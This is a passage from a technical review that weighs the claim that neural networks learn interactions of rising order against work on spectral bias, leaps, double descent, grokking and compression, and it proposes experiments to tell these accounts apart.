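Computing the interactions for one prompt took Zhang and colleagues 30 to 50 seconds. At that rate, following 100 prompts through 20 checkpoints would take about 22 hours. Without a faster method, such as the Berkeley group's, going from ten words to twenty would raise the time per prompt to between 9 and 14 hours.

The choice of words also limits what the studies can detect. Li and colleagues drew ten random words from each of 100 sentences, excluding stop words, which are common words that carry little meaning by themselves. Standard lists of stop words often include "not", so the analysis could miss how a model handles negation. If a sentence has 30 eligible words, a random sample of ten will include all four words of a given order-4 interaction less than 1% of the time. As with image patches, the interaction will usually appear at a lower order or not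 at all. In their August 2026 paper, Zhang and colleagues instead chose meaningful words and phrases by hand.

The fine-tuning study has an even tighter limit because it looks only at the first response token. That may be enough for a one-word emotion label, but an open-ended answer might begin with "The" whether it is right or wrong, and a long legal argument might always begin with the same stock phrase. The interactions behind that token would reveal little about whether fine-tuning had improved the model's legal reasoning.

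## Simplicity bias and other measures of what is simple

Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks to learn simple functions first, or to prefer them when several functions would fit the training data. Researchers outside Zhang's group have found it in many forms, and the rise in interaction order during the second phase of training appears to be another. But the meaning of "simple" varies across this research, and *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) notes that several of these meanings aren't equivalent. The other findings are therefore evidence for the second phase only to the extent that their measures of simplicity agree with interaction order.

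### Low frequencies first

Any reasonable function of one number can be written as a sum of waves. A neural network trained to reproduce the function usually fits the slowly varying waves before the fast ones, a tendency called spectral bias or the frequency principle. *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018) tested this on a sum of ten waves, and the network fitted the slow ones first even when the fastest was ten times as strong as the slowest. The fast waves it learned were also less robust, which resembles the group's finding that noise disturbs high-order interactions most.

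*The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) derives the effect from gradient descent for very wide, shallow networks and uniformly distributed inputs. *On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods* (2025) reviews evidence on how general the effect is, drawn from high-dimensional problems and from other optimizers, such as L-BFGS. *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026) stresses that the strength of the bias depends on the activation function, the nonlinear step inside each neuron. ReLU, which has a kink at zero, weakens the bias.

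A function can have high frequency and low interaction order, or the reverse. The function sin(50x₁) varies very quickly but has only one variable, so its only interaction has order 1. The product x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ varies slowly, but with baselines of zero its only interaction has order 6. Masking sets each variable to either its real value or its baseline, so it doesn't measure how the output varies in between.

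Low frequency doesn't reliably indicate good generalization either. *Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs, 2021) found that changes to training that raised test accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to produce functions with higher frequencies overall, but lower frequencies near the examples of each class. Judging these networks by their average frequency would make the more accurate ones look worse, and average interaction order could mislead in the same way.

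### Simple classifiers and simple statistics

*SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019) compared a large network with simpler classifiers, including shallower networks. Early in training, a simple classifier accounted for nearly all the information about the labels in the large network's predictions. The large network later learned more, but it retained the information it shared with the simple classifier, even while it overfitted. A network can keep giving the same answers while the interactions behind them change, so this result is compatible with the high turnover that Ren, Zheng and colleagues found among individual interactions.

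Another version of simplicity bias concerns the statistics of the data. The position paper *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) summarizes work in which networks first learned the average input of each class, then how pairs of input values vary together, and later the relations among larger groups. It also suggests an alternative explanation, that networks may learn common patterns first and that the simple patterns in natural data may happen to be the common ones.

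The same explanation could apply to interactions. A set of six image patches can never occur more often than any one of its members, so order and rarity are hard to separate. Researchers could train a network on data where a four-input pattern appears in 40% of samples and an unrelated but equally reliable single-input cue appears in 2%. If the network learned the four-input pattern first, frequency would matter more than order.

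The work closest to the group's is *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, by Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024). They asked when a transformer learns relations among two, three or more tokens of text. They built special transformers that can represent relations among at most 3 tokens with two layers, 9 with four and 33 with six. They used each one to rewrite 620 held-out passages from TinyStories, a collection of short stories in simple English. The rewritten passages, called clones, keep only the relations that that transformer can represent.

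Next they trained an ordinary BERT-like model on the original stories and measured its loss on each clone. The losses were almost the same up to about 6,000 steps. The loss on the order-3 clone hardly changed after 10,000 steps, and the loss on the order-9 clone levelled off after 30,000. The loss on the order-33 clone was still falling at 100,000. A small GPT-style model showed the same sequence.

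This is good independent evidence that networks learn low-order structure first, but order here is a property of the text rather than of a network's output on one input. It also counts the predicted token, so an order-3 relation, which joins two visible tokens to the predicted one, corresponds roughly to an interaction of order 2. The clones are also imperfect, since the researchers couldn't rule out leftover correlations from the rewriting.

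The clones came from held-out stories, and the model's loss on the high-order clone kept falling, so in this case the high-order structure that the model learned late was useful on new text. The result doesn't support the idea that rising order marks overfitting.

Rende and colleagues trained a three-layer network on sequences generated from relations among four tokens. The loss plateaued at the lowest level possible with pairs, then at the lowest possible with triples, before the network learned the full solution. The pairs and triples approximated a more complex rule, much as low-order interactions do in the group's regression model. The researchers' theoretical analysis covers a simplified two-layer network and doesn't predict how long each stage lasts or how much data it needs.

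### Staircases and leaps

A more precise theory exists for functions of binary inputs. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, studied networks with d inputs, each +1 or −1, trained on a target function that depends on only a few of them. They wrote the target as a sum of products of inputs, which is its Fourier description because each product is a parity function. The degree of a product is the number of inputs in it.

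These two functions both have degree 4:

- a staircase, z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄
- a single product, z₁z₂z₃z₄

The staircase is much easier to learn than the single product. The term z₁ gives the network a signal about the first input alone. Once the network uses z₁, the term z₁z₂ helps it find z₂, and so on. In the single product, no group of one, two or three inputs gives any information about the answer, so the network has to find all four together.

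Abbe and colleagues call the size of the largest necessary jump the leap. To calculate it, we add the products one at a time, in the order that keeps the largest jump as small as possible, and count the new inputs each one brings in. The leap is the largest count, which is 1 for the staircase and 4 for the single product. They conjecture that with d inputs, a function with leap L takes about d^(L−1) training steps, or about d steps if L is 1. With 100 inputs, that means about 100 steps for the staircase and a million for the single product, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

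They proved a version of this for a class of functions with Gaussian inputs and two-layer networks, with some technical changes to the training procedure. They also showed an example with 100 binary inputs and products of degree 1, 5, 9 and 14. The network learned the products in that order, with a plateau in the loss before each new group of inputs.

The conjecture allows exceptions when the products have special weights. For example, z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₁z₂z₃ has leap 1, but its equal weights make it degenerate. *The merged-staircase property* (2022) compared it with a version whose weights differed by 1%.

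### The same rule in two descriptions

Leap and interaction order use different building blocks, so a rule that is simple in one description can be complicated in the other. Suppose the correct output is +1 if an even number of three inputs are present and −1 if an odd number are. This rule is a single Fourier term, but the AND formula gives it effects of −2 for each input, +4 for each pair and −8 for all three, for a total absolute effect of 26.

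An AND of three inputs is the reverse case. It has only one interaction, of order 3 with an effect of 1, but its Fourier description has all eight possible terms, including the constant, each with a weight of size 1/8.

The table compares four rules. Sensitivity, another common measure, is the number of inputs whose reversal would change the answer, averaged over all samples.

| Rule | AND effects | Fourier terms, without the constant | Leap | Sensitivity |
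|---|---|---|---|---|
| One input | one, order 1 | one, degree 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AND of three | one, order 3 | seven, degrees 1 to 3 | 1 | 0.75 |
| OR of three | seven, orders 1 to 3 | seven, degrees 1 to 3 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Parity of three | seven, orders 1 to 3 | one, degree 3 | 3 | 3 |

An AND of three inputs is more complex than a single input by interaction order but simpler by sensitivity, because its output is nearly always 0. The rule that needs six inputs has a sensitivity of only 0.19. It also has leap 1, although its equal Fourier weights might make it an exception to the conjecture.

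The OR row shows that interaction order also depends on which state counts as absent. Ren and colleagues show that swapping the masked and present states would turn the seven AND effects of an OR into one, with the opposite sign to the OR effect. The swap changes some signs in the Fourier description, but no term's degree or strength. Allowing both AND and OR interactions removes this problem for pure ANDs and pure ORs, but parity remains complicated whichever state is called absent.

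Both descriptions give a function the same highest level. A function with no Fourier terms above degree 3 has no AND interactions above order 3, and vice versa. The group's distributions over orders measure how strength is distributed below that level, which differs between the two descriptions.

This leads to different predictions about training. Suppose a network learns an AND of three by adding its Fourier terms in order of degree. These are the AND effects at each stage:

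| Fourier terms learned | Each single input | Each pair | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to degree 1 | +0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Up to degree 2 | −0.25 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Up to degree 3 | 0 | 0 | +1 |

The single-input effects appear, change sign and then vanish. A network that strictly added the correct AND interactions from low order to high would never show these effects, because the finished rule has no interactions below order 3. Zhou and colleagues observed temporary low-order interactions when they trained a network on a high-order AND, and this fits "low degree first" better than a strict "low order first". The group describes its three-variable regression model in terms of order, but the model also gives the single inputs positive and then negative effects as the noise falls, so it is closer to learning by degree than that description suggests.

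The two claims are completely distinct for a parity rule. A network that learned the parity of three inputs in one jump would acquire AND interactions of orders 1, 2 and 3 at the same time, so it would have no low-order stage.

*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) argues that different measures of simplicity are probably highly correlated outside carefully constructed functions. That is plausible for photographs, but nobody has measured both AND interactions and Fourier terms during the same training run. Researchers could recalculate the second phase from data they already have, because the 1,024 masked outputs that give the AND effects also give all the Fourier terms. If the Fourier strength also moved steadily to higher degrees, the finding would no longer depend on the choice of AND interactions.

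### Noise and the choice of architecture

Two 2026 papers tested simplicity bias on noisy binary data. In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) randomly flipped some input bits during training and tested the networks on clean inputs. Transformers often learned sparse parity and majority rules despite the noise. With noisy inputs, the median transformer did better on the majority rules than the best of 300 LSTMs, an older type of network for sequences. But transformers usually failed on randomly chosen rules that depend on a few bits, even when their accuracy on noisy data was close to the best possible.

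The reason is that noise can make the wrong rule the best one to learn. Suppose each bit has a 10% chance of being flipped. If we calculate the parity of four bits from the noisy inputs, the answer is still right 70% of the time, so parity remains the best guess. For an AND of seven bits, when all seven appear to be present, they really are only 48% of the time. The most accurate rule on the noisy data is therefore to always answer 0, which never detects when all seven bits are present.

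In the group's regression model, noise also leads to low order by making a simpler solution optimal. Peters and colleagues, however, added the noise themselves and knew the correct rule, so they could see that the simpler solution was worse.

Paren compared transformers with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are plain fully connected networks, on parity rules with noisy labels. The transformers handled noise better but had difficulty learning complex rules that predicted the label well, while the MLPs improved steadily with more data. When the number of training steps was fixed, adding distinct examples sometimes slowed the transformers' learning and so lowered their accuracy. The transformers also had about 35 times as many parameters and different regularization and learning rates, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture. Still, it suggests that the timing of the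 second phase could depend on the type of network. The group has reported the two phases in convolutional networks and transformers, but on different tasks, so its results can't show whether the timing depends on the network.

### What gradient descent explains

Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) give a more general derivation in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*. They call a solution simple if it needs few units, where a unit is a neuron, a convolutional kernel or an attention head. If the slope of the loss is zero at a small network's solution, the same solution is also a stationary point for a larger network of the same kind. In the larger network it is often a saddle, meaning that the loss can still fall in some directions. Training slows near the saddle, moves away from it as the network starts using another unit, and then approaches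 the next saddle.

In linear networks, the stages come from the data. Near the start, each direction in the weights grows exponentially at a rate set by how strongly it relates the inputs to the outputs. Suppose the weights start at about 0.001 and the strongest direction grows twice as fast as the next. When the strongest reaches 1, the next is still at about 0.03, so the network has learned little besides the strongest direction. If the next direction instead grows 90% as fast as the strongest, it reaches about 0.5 by then, and the stages overlap.

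The results about stationary points cover many architectures, but the detailed analysis of training covers only two-layer networks with small initial weights. According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), nobody has established saddle-to-saddle learning throughout training in deeper networks. A network with few units can also compute a high-order interaction. For example, if present inputs are 1 and absent inputs are 0, a single ReLU neuron that adds six inputs and subtracts 5 computes an AND of order 6.

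The interaction account has no comparable derivation, because its regression model replaces training steps with falling noise. In the theory of leaps, each step uses a new sample, so d^(L−1) steps also require d^(L−1) samples. Nothing in the group's work predicts how much data a network needs, such as how many photographs it would need before its order-5 interactions began to generalize.

Interactions can be measured on a single sample, whereas frequency, leap and the number of units describe a whole function. For example, two photographs can have different distributions of interactions over orders in the same network at the same epoch. This could be valuable if such differences turn out to predict errors or memorization.

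Most of these theories also lack the initial phase of noise removal, partly because they start from tiny initial weights. A network with such weights has an output close to zero, so there is hardly any noise to remove. Researchers could check this by training the same network from smaller and smaller initial weights. The raw strength of the initial interactions should shrink towards zero, while the later rise in interaction order should remain.

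### When the simple cue is the wrong one

Simplicity bias is often used to explain why networks generalize well, but it can also make them fail. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly et al., 2020) gives the example of telling white swans from bears. Color alone classifies most pictures correctly but fails on polar bears, whereas shape works for nearly all pictures.

They tested this by joining a handwritten digit to a photograph. A zero always came with a car, and a one with a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. The networks relied entirely on the digit. Shuffling the digits among the images left the networks unable to separate the classes, while shuffling the photographs made almost no difference.

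In some of the artificial datasets, the simple feature was also less reliable. A straight boundary could classify at most 95% of the samples correctly, while the complex features allowed 100%. The networks still relied only on the simple feature, so simplicity bias reduced accuracy even on new data of the same kind. Training several networks together or training on adversarial examples didn't reliably help.

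Shah and colleagues defined a feature as simpler if the boundary between classes had fewer straight pieces. Each of their artificial complex features was a single number whose range alternated between the classes several times. Interaction order would not distinguish these from the simple features, because both have order 1 if we treat each original feature as one input variable.

More data can remove this reliance on a simple cue, but can also create reliance on a complex one. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as finding the shortest description of the training labels. The description's length is the number of bits needed to describe a rule plus the number needed to correct its mistakes on N samples. A more complex rule gives a shorter total description once it saves more bits on corrections than it adds to the rule's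 description.

For example, suppose a rule based on color takes 100 bits to describe and 0.5 bits per sample to correct its errors, while a rule based on shape takes 2,000 bits and 0.1 bits per sample. The shape rule gives the shorter total description once the number of samples N exceeds 1,900/0.4 = 4,750. With fewer samples, we should expect the network to use color.

Marty and colleagues tested this by training networks to classify handwritten digits as smaller or greater than 5. The digits' colors were partly related to the answer. Some experiments also added a small watermark, which was very informative but came from a large bank of patterns that the network had to memorize. As the training set grew, networks switched from relying on color to relying on shape in one experiment, and from shape to the watermark in another. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of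 0.976.

The researchers estimated the length of each rule from how many samples a network needed to learn that rule alone. The theory therefore uses how networks learn each cue separately to predict which cue a network will use when several are available, but it doesn't explain why one cue is easier to learn than another. It does show that simplicity bias can be harmful or protective in the same network, depending on the amount of data. Networks favored the color shortcut when they had too little data and the watermark, which would fail in a new setting, when they had too much.

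In the interaction account, the color shortcut could easily count as the best kind of pattern. If each colored patch separately raised the correct answer's score, the shortcut would consist of order-1 interactions. A reference model trained on digits colored the same way would share these interactions, so they would be both low-order and "generalizable", even though they would be the first to fail if the colors changed.

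The shortcut wouldn't always have a low order, though. If any one of ten colored patches were enough to determine the answer, so that the other nine added nothing, the same cue would be an OR interaction of order 10. Its measured order would depend on whether the network adds up the evidence from the patches or needs only one, even though the cue is equally simple and equally unreliable in both cases. A reference model trained on digits with random colors would identify it as a shortcut either way.

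## Double descent, grokking and accounts in which compression comes last

In the interaction account, the last stage of training is the least useful, because the network keeps adding higher-order interactions and few of them generalize to new data. This is hard to reconcile with networks that fit their training data perfectly and still predict well on new data, or that start to predict well only long after fitting it. Some rival accounts hold that networks become simpler at the end of training, when the interaction account says they become more complex.

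### Double descent, benign overfitting and grokking

In double descent, test error falls, rises to a peak and then falls again. This can happen as a network gets larger, trains for longer or gets more data. The peak usually comes near the interpolation threshold, where the network can first fit all its training data. A common explanation for the peak over model size is that a network at the threshold has barely enough parameters to fit everything, so the function it learns has to bend sharply to fit noise. A larger network can fit the same data in many ways, and training tends to find a smoother one.

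Mikhail Belkin and colleagues named double descent in 2019, though *Triple descent and the two kinds of overfitting* (2020) notes that a similar peak in least-squares regression had been known for decades. Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues then found the effect in modern deep networks. They also found that wrong training labels make the peak higher, according to *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (2025).

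Theorists can now derive the double descent curve for linear models and some simple networks, but according to *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), there is still no complete theory for deep networks. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that suitable regularization should remove the peak, and that the peak generally doesn't appear when researchers scale up language models.

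Benign overfitting means that a network fits noisy training data exactly with little harm to its predictions on new data. Peter Bartlett and colleagues showed in 2020 that, in linear regression, the harm stays small if the model can spread the noise over many directions that hardly matter for prediction.

Grokking is a long delay between fitting the training data and generalizing. Alethea Power and colleagues reported it in 2022 in small networks trained on tables of arithmetic and other operations. Test accuracy stayed low long after training accuracy was perfect, then rose sharply. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measures the delay as the number of epochs from reaching 99% training accuracy to reaching 98% validation accuracy. It attributes the delay to a competition between the time needed to memorize and the time needed to generalize.

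*Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) attributes the delay to a mismatch between these tasks and standard architectures, and reports that networks with learned activation functions showed almost no delay. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent*, Wang, Kevrekidis and Belkin (2026) derive a sufficient condition for delayed generalization, which is that the training error becomes small before the function's oscillations around the training examples die down.

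### What a second descent would require

If late training added only interactions that fail on new data, test error would level off or rise instead of falling a second time. The mathematical model of Ren, Zhang and colleagues doesn't allow for a late simplification either, because as its noise falls, the balance shifts only towards higher-order interactions.

Something else would have to happen late in training. The network could remove the harmful interactions, keep them while their effects on test images begin to cancel out, or confine them to a few training images, such as those with wrong labels.

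Cancellation among high-order effects could lower test error without changing their order or total strength. Suppose simple interactions give the right class log odds of 2 on every test image, and the network also has 100 high-order effects of size 0.2 with random signs. Their total strength is 20, but their sum has a standard deviation of only 2, so the network misclassifies about 16% of the images. Spreading the same total strength over 400 effects of size 0.05 lowers the standard deviation to 1 and the error rate to 2.3%. A salience threshold of 0.1 would count all the effects in the first case and none in the second, so the high-order effects would appear to have been removed.

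The interaction account can accommodate benign overfitting most simply through confinement, meaning that the network would fit a mislabeled image through effects that appear only on that image or close copies of it. This agrees with the finding by Zhang, Cheng and colleagues that complex interactions emerge on only a few samples. But high-order interactions would then do little harm on new images. Confinement could produce a second descent only if the effects first spread to other images and later narrowed.

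The second fall in error could also come from useful patterns that take longer to learn. Pezeshki (2021), in *Multi-scale Feature Learning Dynamics*, studied a linear model in which quickly learned features overfit while slower ones were only starting to fit, and learning the slower ones then reduced the error. If this happens in image classifiers, late training adds many interactions that generalize. But He and colleagues describe the opposite in their third phase, when few of the new interactions have a match in the reference model.

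The evidence over training time favors some kind of smoothing. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) followed convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, with 20% of the labels wrong, for up to 4,000 epochs. In the wider networks, test error went through a double descent, and so did the Jacobian norm, which measures how strongly the output responds to small changes in the input. Interaction order, which measures how many image patches act together, might have behaved differently. The interaction researchers' own runs lasted 256 or 512 epochs, with few wrong labels or none, and could have ended before any second descent.

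### Interaction order across model size

No published study appears to have tracked the group's AND and OR interactions through double descent or grokking. *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition* (2024) measures higher-order interactions during grokking, but between neurons instead of input variables.

The closest work on double descent uses Fourier terms. Demyanenko, Feinauer and colleagues (2024), in *The twin peaks of learning neural networks*, measured the mean dimension, which is the average degree of a function's Fourier terms, weighted by their squared size:

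M = Σ |u| · f̂(u)² / Σ f̂(u)², summed over all non-empty sets u of inputs.

Here f̂(u) is the weight of the term for the set u. The researchers estimated the mean dimension on random inputs in which every pixel was −1 or +1, so they needed no real images.

Across trained networks of increasing size, the mean dimension peaked at about the size where the networks first fit all their training data, close to the peak in test error, and then fell. The networks included two-layer networks on MNIST with 20% wrong labels and versions of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 15% wrong labels. When networks were trained on random labels before switching to the correct ones, a longer first stage led to a higher final mean dimension and higher test error.

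This is good independent evidence that high order and poor generalization occur together. It also shows that larger networks can fit wrong labels with a lower average order than networks at the threshold. However, measurements on random inputs would miss memorization confined to single images. With ten binary inputs, a response to one exact combination contributes only about a thousandth of its squared size to the variance. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so a random input almost never comes near a training image. The fall in mean dimension is therefore compatible with both removal and confinement.

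Mean dimension can also peak when test error does not. Demyanenko and colleagues calculated both for a two-layer network with a fixed random first layer, using the best amount of regularization for each network size. As size increased, test error fell steadily, but mean dimension still rose and then fell. The correct rule was linear, with a mean dimension of 1, yet the networks that generalized best had a higher mean dimension.

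### Modular addition

The standard task for studying grokking is modular addition, in which a network receives two numbers, a and b, and must output the remainder when a + b is divided by p. The plus and equals signs are the same in every example, so they can be treated as fixed context. That leaves a and b as the only input variables, so no interaction can exceed order 2.

Suppose p is 113. One number alone gives no information about the answer, so when one or both numbers are masked, a well-calibrated network gives the right answer a probability of 1/113, or log odds of −4.7. If it gives the right answer a probability of 99% on the intact input, the log odds are 4.6. The single effects are zero, and the AND effect of the pair is 4.6 + 4.7 + 4.7 − 4.7 = 9.3.

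A network that has merely memorized this pair can produce the same outputs. It then has the same interaction, with the same order and effect. Order therefore can't distinguish the memorizing solution from the general one or show when a network moves from one to the other.

The reference-model test can go wrong here too. Suppose the target network has memorized its half of the addition table, while the reference model, trained on the other half, has learned to add. Both networks have a large positive pair effect on the target's training pairs, so the test classifies the memorized interactions as generalizable.

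Writing each number in binary would give 14 variables. But carrying digits makes addition itself depend on many of them at once, so low order still wouldn't identify the general solution.

Frequency does separate the two solutions. Any function of the two numbers a and b is a sum of waves, each with one frequency for a and one for b. With p = 113, there are 112² = 12,544 waves that depend on both numbers, all of order 2. Whether the answer equals a particular number c depends only on the sum of a and b, so the general rule needs only the 112 waves whose two frequencies are equal. A random table would usually need all 12,544.

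Neel Nanda and colleagues showed in 2023 that a transformer can learn to add using just a few such frequencies. In *Where Grokking Happens*, Yang (2026) examined how a network changes as it comes to rely on them, training two-block transformers on about 30% of the addition table for p = 47. All 12 runs grokked, with a median delay of 3,725 steps.

Yang switched parts of the network on and off in every combination and used Shapley values, another way of dividing up a joint effect, to find which parts contributed. All the main parts became more useful for unseen pairs. Removing selected frequencies from the first attention layer also did more damage after generalization than before, by 2.8 bits per unseen example and 1.1 bits per training example. The network seems to have recoded what it already computed, without any change in order.

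Order can vary in sparse parity, where the answer is the parity of a few bits hidden among many. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (Haris, Zhang and Yoshida, 2026) trained transformers on parities of two or three bits, with some training labels flipped. It measured noise stability, which is high when adding noise to all the inputs at once changes the output little. A Fourier term of degree k contributes its squared coefficient times ρᵏ to the stability, where ρ is the correlation between the clean and noisy inputs. High-order terms therefore lower the stability. For example, a parity of three bits has a stability of 0.125 at ρ = 0.5.

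The stability started high and began to fall towards the target's value well before the validation loss suddenly dropped. This suggests that the order of the network's interactions rose before the network generalized. Part of the fall may have another cause. A constant output is perfectly stable, so an untrained network whose output hardly varies would score high even if the little variation it had were of high order.

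If a network memorizes first, its stability should fall below the target's and then rise as it generalizes. Suppose a network has stored the right answers for 200 of the 1,024 combinations of ten bits and outputs zero for the rest. Its stability, divided by the total squared size of its terms, is about 0.07, while the target's is 0.125. Haris and colleagues describe a decrease towards the target's stability, so their network may never have memorized in this way.

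### Compression at the end

The best-known theory that puts compression last is the information bottleneck, which Naftali Tishby and colleagues developed. It describes a hidden layer T by I(T;X), the information the layer carries about the input, and I(T;Y), the information it carries about the label. In 2017, Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported that both rise early in training, and that I(T;X) then slowly falls while I(T;Y) stays high, as if the network were discarding irrelevant details.

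Andrew Saxe and colleagues disputed this in 2018. They found compression with tanh neurons, whose output flattens at large values, but not with ReLU neurons, and networks that didn't compress could still generalize well. Ivan Chelombiev and colleagues replied in 2019, using other estimators to show that compression doesn't require neurons whose output flattens. But only compression in the last layer was associated with better generalization.

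Part of the dispute is about measurement. If 1,024 inputs each produce a different activation in a hidden layer, the layer carries 10 bits about which input it received. Researchers usually sort activations into bins before calculating the information. If training moves the activations closer together until each bin holds four inputs, the estimate falls to 8 bits, but narrower bins would still give 10. Ziv Goldfeld and colleagues argued in 2019 that the measured compression reflects this kind of clustering. The layer doesn't literally lose information when its activations cluster, though clustering may well matter for generalization.

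de Mello Koch and Ghosh (2025), in *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics*, combine the information bottleneck with double descent and grokking. They propose that training consists of rapid curve fitting followed by slow coarse-graining, in which the network discards detail. They trained small transformers for a million steps on modular division and on the multiplication table of S₅, the group of all rearrangements of five objects. On division, the training error vanished after about 5,000 steps, but the network generalized only after about 100,000. The start of compression roughly coincided with the start of the second descent and of generalization on both tasks.

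This agreement is weaker than it looks, because test error is roughly test accuracy turned upside down, so the rise in accuracy and the second fall in error are nearly the same event. Only the information measurement is independent, and there are just two tasks. de Mello Koch and Ghosh also suggest that coarse-graining might work by reducing the number of regions in which the network acts as a linear function, but they don't derive this from training. Some theories of grokking attribute simplification to weight decay, but that can't explain it here because their runs used none.

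Other measurements differ on when compression happens. Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, tracked the effective rank of the embedding, roughly the number of independent directions the network uses to represent the numbers. In one plain fully connected network, the rank was about 48 when the network generalized and about 12 much later. In networks of this kind, the rank took at least 10,000 steps after generalization to settle. In a transformer, adding a normalization layer cut the share of compression completed by the time of generalization from 87% to 25%. Compression that happens mostly after generalization can't have made the network generalize. Yang found no general fall in dimension during the transition.

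*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) offers some causal evidence on the other side. Mixing 10% of another example's representation into each one prevented the network's representations from collapsing and delayed grokking by about 5,000 steps on average, although all ten runs still generalized. But the mixing also adds misleading information from examples with other answers, which could slow learning by itself. A control for this could add equally disruptive noise that still lets the representations collapse.

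### Whether the two sequences conflict

Interaction order can rise while a network compresses information about its input. Suppose the right answer is an AND of six inputs, each present half the time, and the last hidden unit at first counts how many are present. Its output then has only order-1 effects and carries 2.33 bits about the input. If the unit later responds only when all six are present, its output has a single interaction of order 6 and carries 0.12 bits, about 95% less than before.

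The accounts also cover different stretches of training. On modular division, about 95% of the steps before generalization came after the training error had vanished. The group's "end of training" could be the start of the long second phase in the coarse-graining account. The compression accounts mostly leave out the initial noise that networks lose in the group's first phase. So a network could lose its initial noise, then gain complex interactions, and much later lose many of them again.

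The two accounts still differ on what happens late in training. In Zhang, Lin and colleagues' account, the risk of overfitting grows, even if accuracy still improves for a while. In the coarse-graining account, this is when the network learns to generalize. Both can be right about different tasks, but not about the same network over the same training steps.

### Experiments that would tell

Sparse parity on ten bits would be a good first test, because interaction order can separate memorization from the general rule. All 1,024 masked samples are also valid inputs, which avoids the problem of choosing a baseline. Researchers would train a network on 200 of them to predict the parity of three of the bits, and continue training long after training accuracy reached 100%. At each checkpoint they would calculate all the AND effects and Fourier terms without a threshold, along with test accuracy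 and the effective rank of the hidden layers.

A lookup table of the 200 answers has a mean Fourier degree of about 4.6, whereas the true rule has a degree of exactly 3 and no AND interactions above order 3. If the network memorizes first, its mean degree should rise above 3 and fall back as test accuracy improves. The timing of the fall in rank would then show whether compression comes before or after generalization. If the degree only climbs towards 3, as the results on noise stability suggest, late growth in order would mean that the network is learning the correct rule.

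Photographs need a second experiment. Researchers could train a wide network on CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels for 4,000 epochs, so that test error falls a second time. They would measure the high-order interactions on test images and on wrongly labelled training images, again without a threshold. Each explanation predicts a different pattern during the second fall:

| Explanation | Strength on test images | Net effect on test images | Strength on wrongly labelled images |
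|---|---|---|---|
| Removal everywhere | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Cancellation | Stays high | Falls | Stays high |
| Confinement | Falls | Falls | Stays high |
| Slower useful patterns | Stays high | Stays high | Stays high |

Removal everywhere should also make the network stop fitting at least some of the wrong labels, which researchers could check from its training accuracy. To test for slower useful patterns, they would need a reference model, because a growing share of the new interactions should match interactions in that model. At the group's reported speed, extracting interactions for 150 images at 40 checkpoints would take about 60 hours.

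If high-order strength on test images fell along with the error, the group's sequence would need a further phase in which high-order interactions are removed or confined. If the strength kept rising while the error fell, rising order would not be a reliable sign of overfitting, even on the kind of data where the group has found it.
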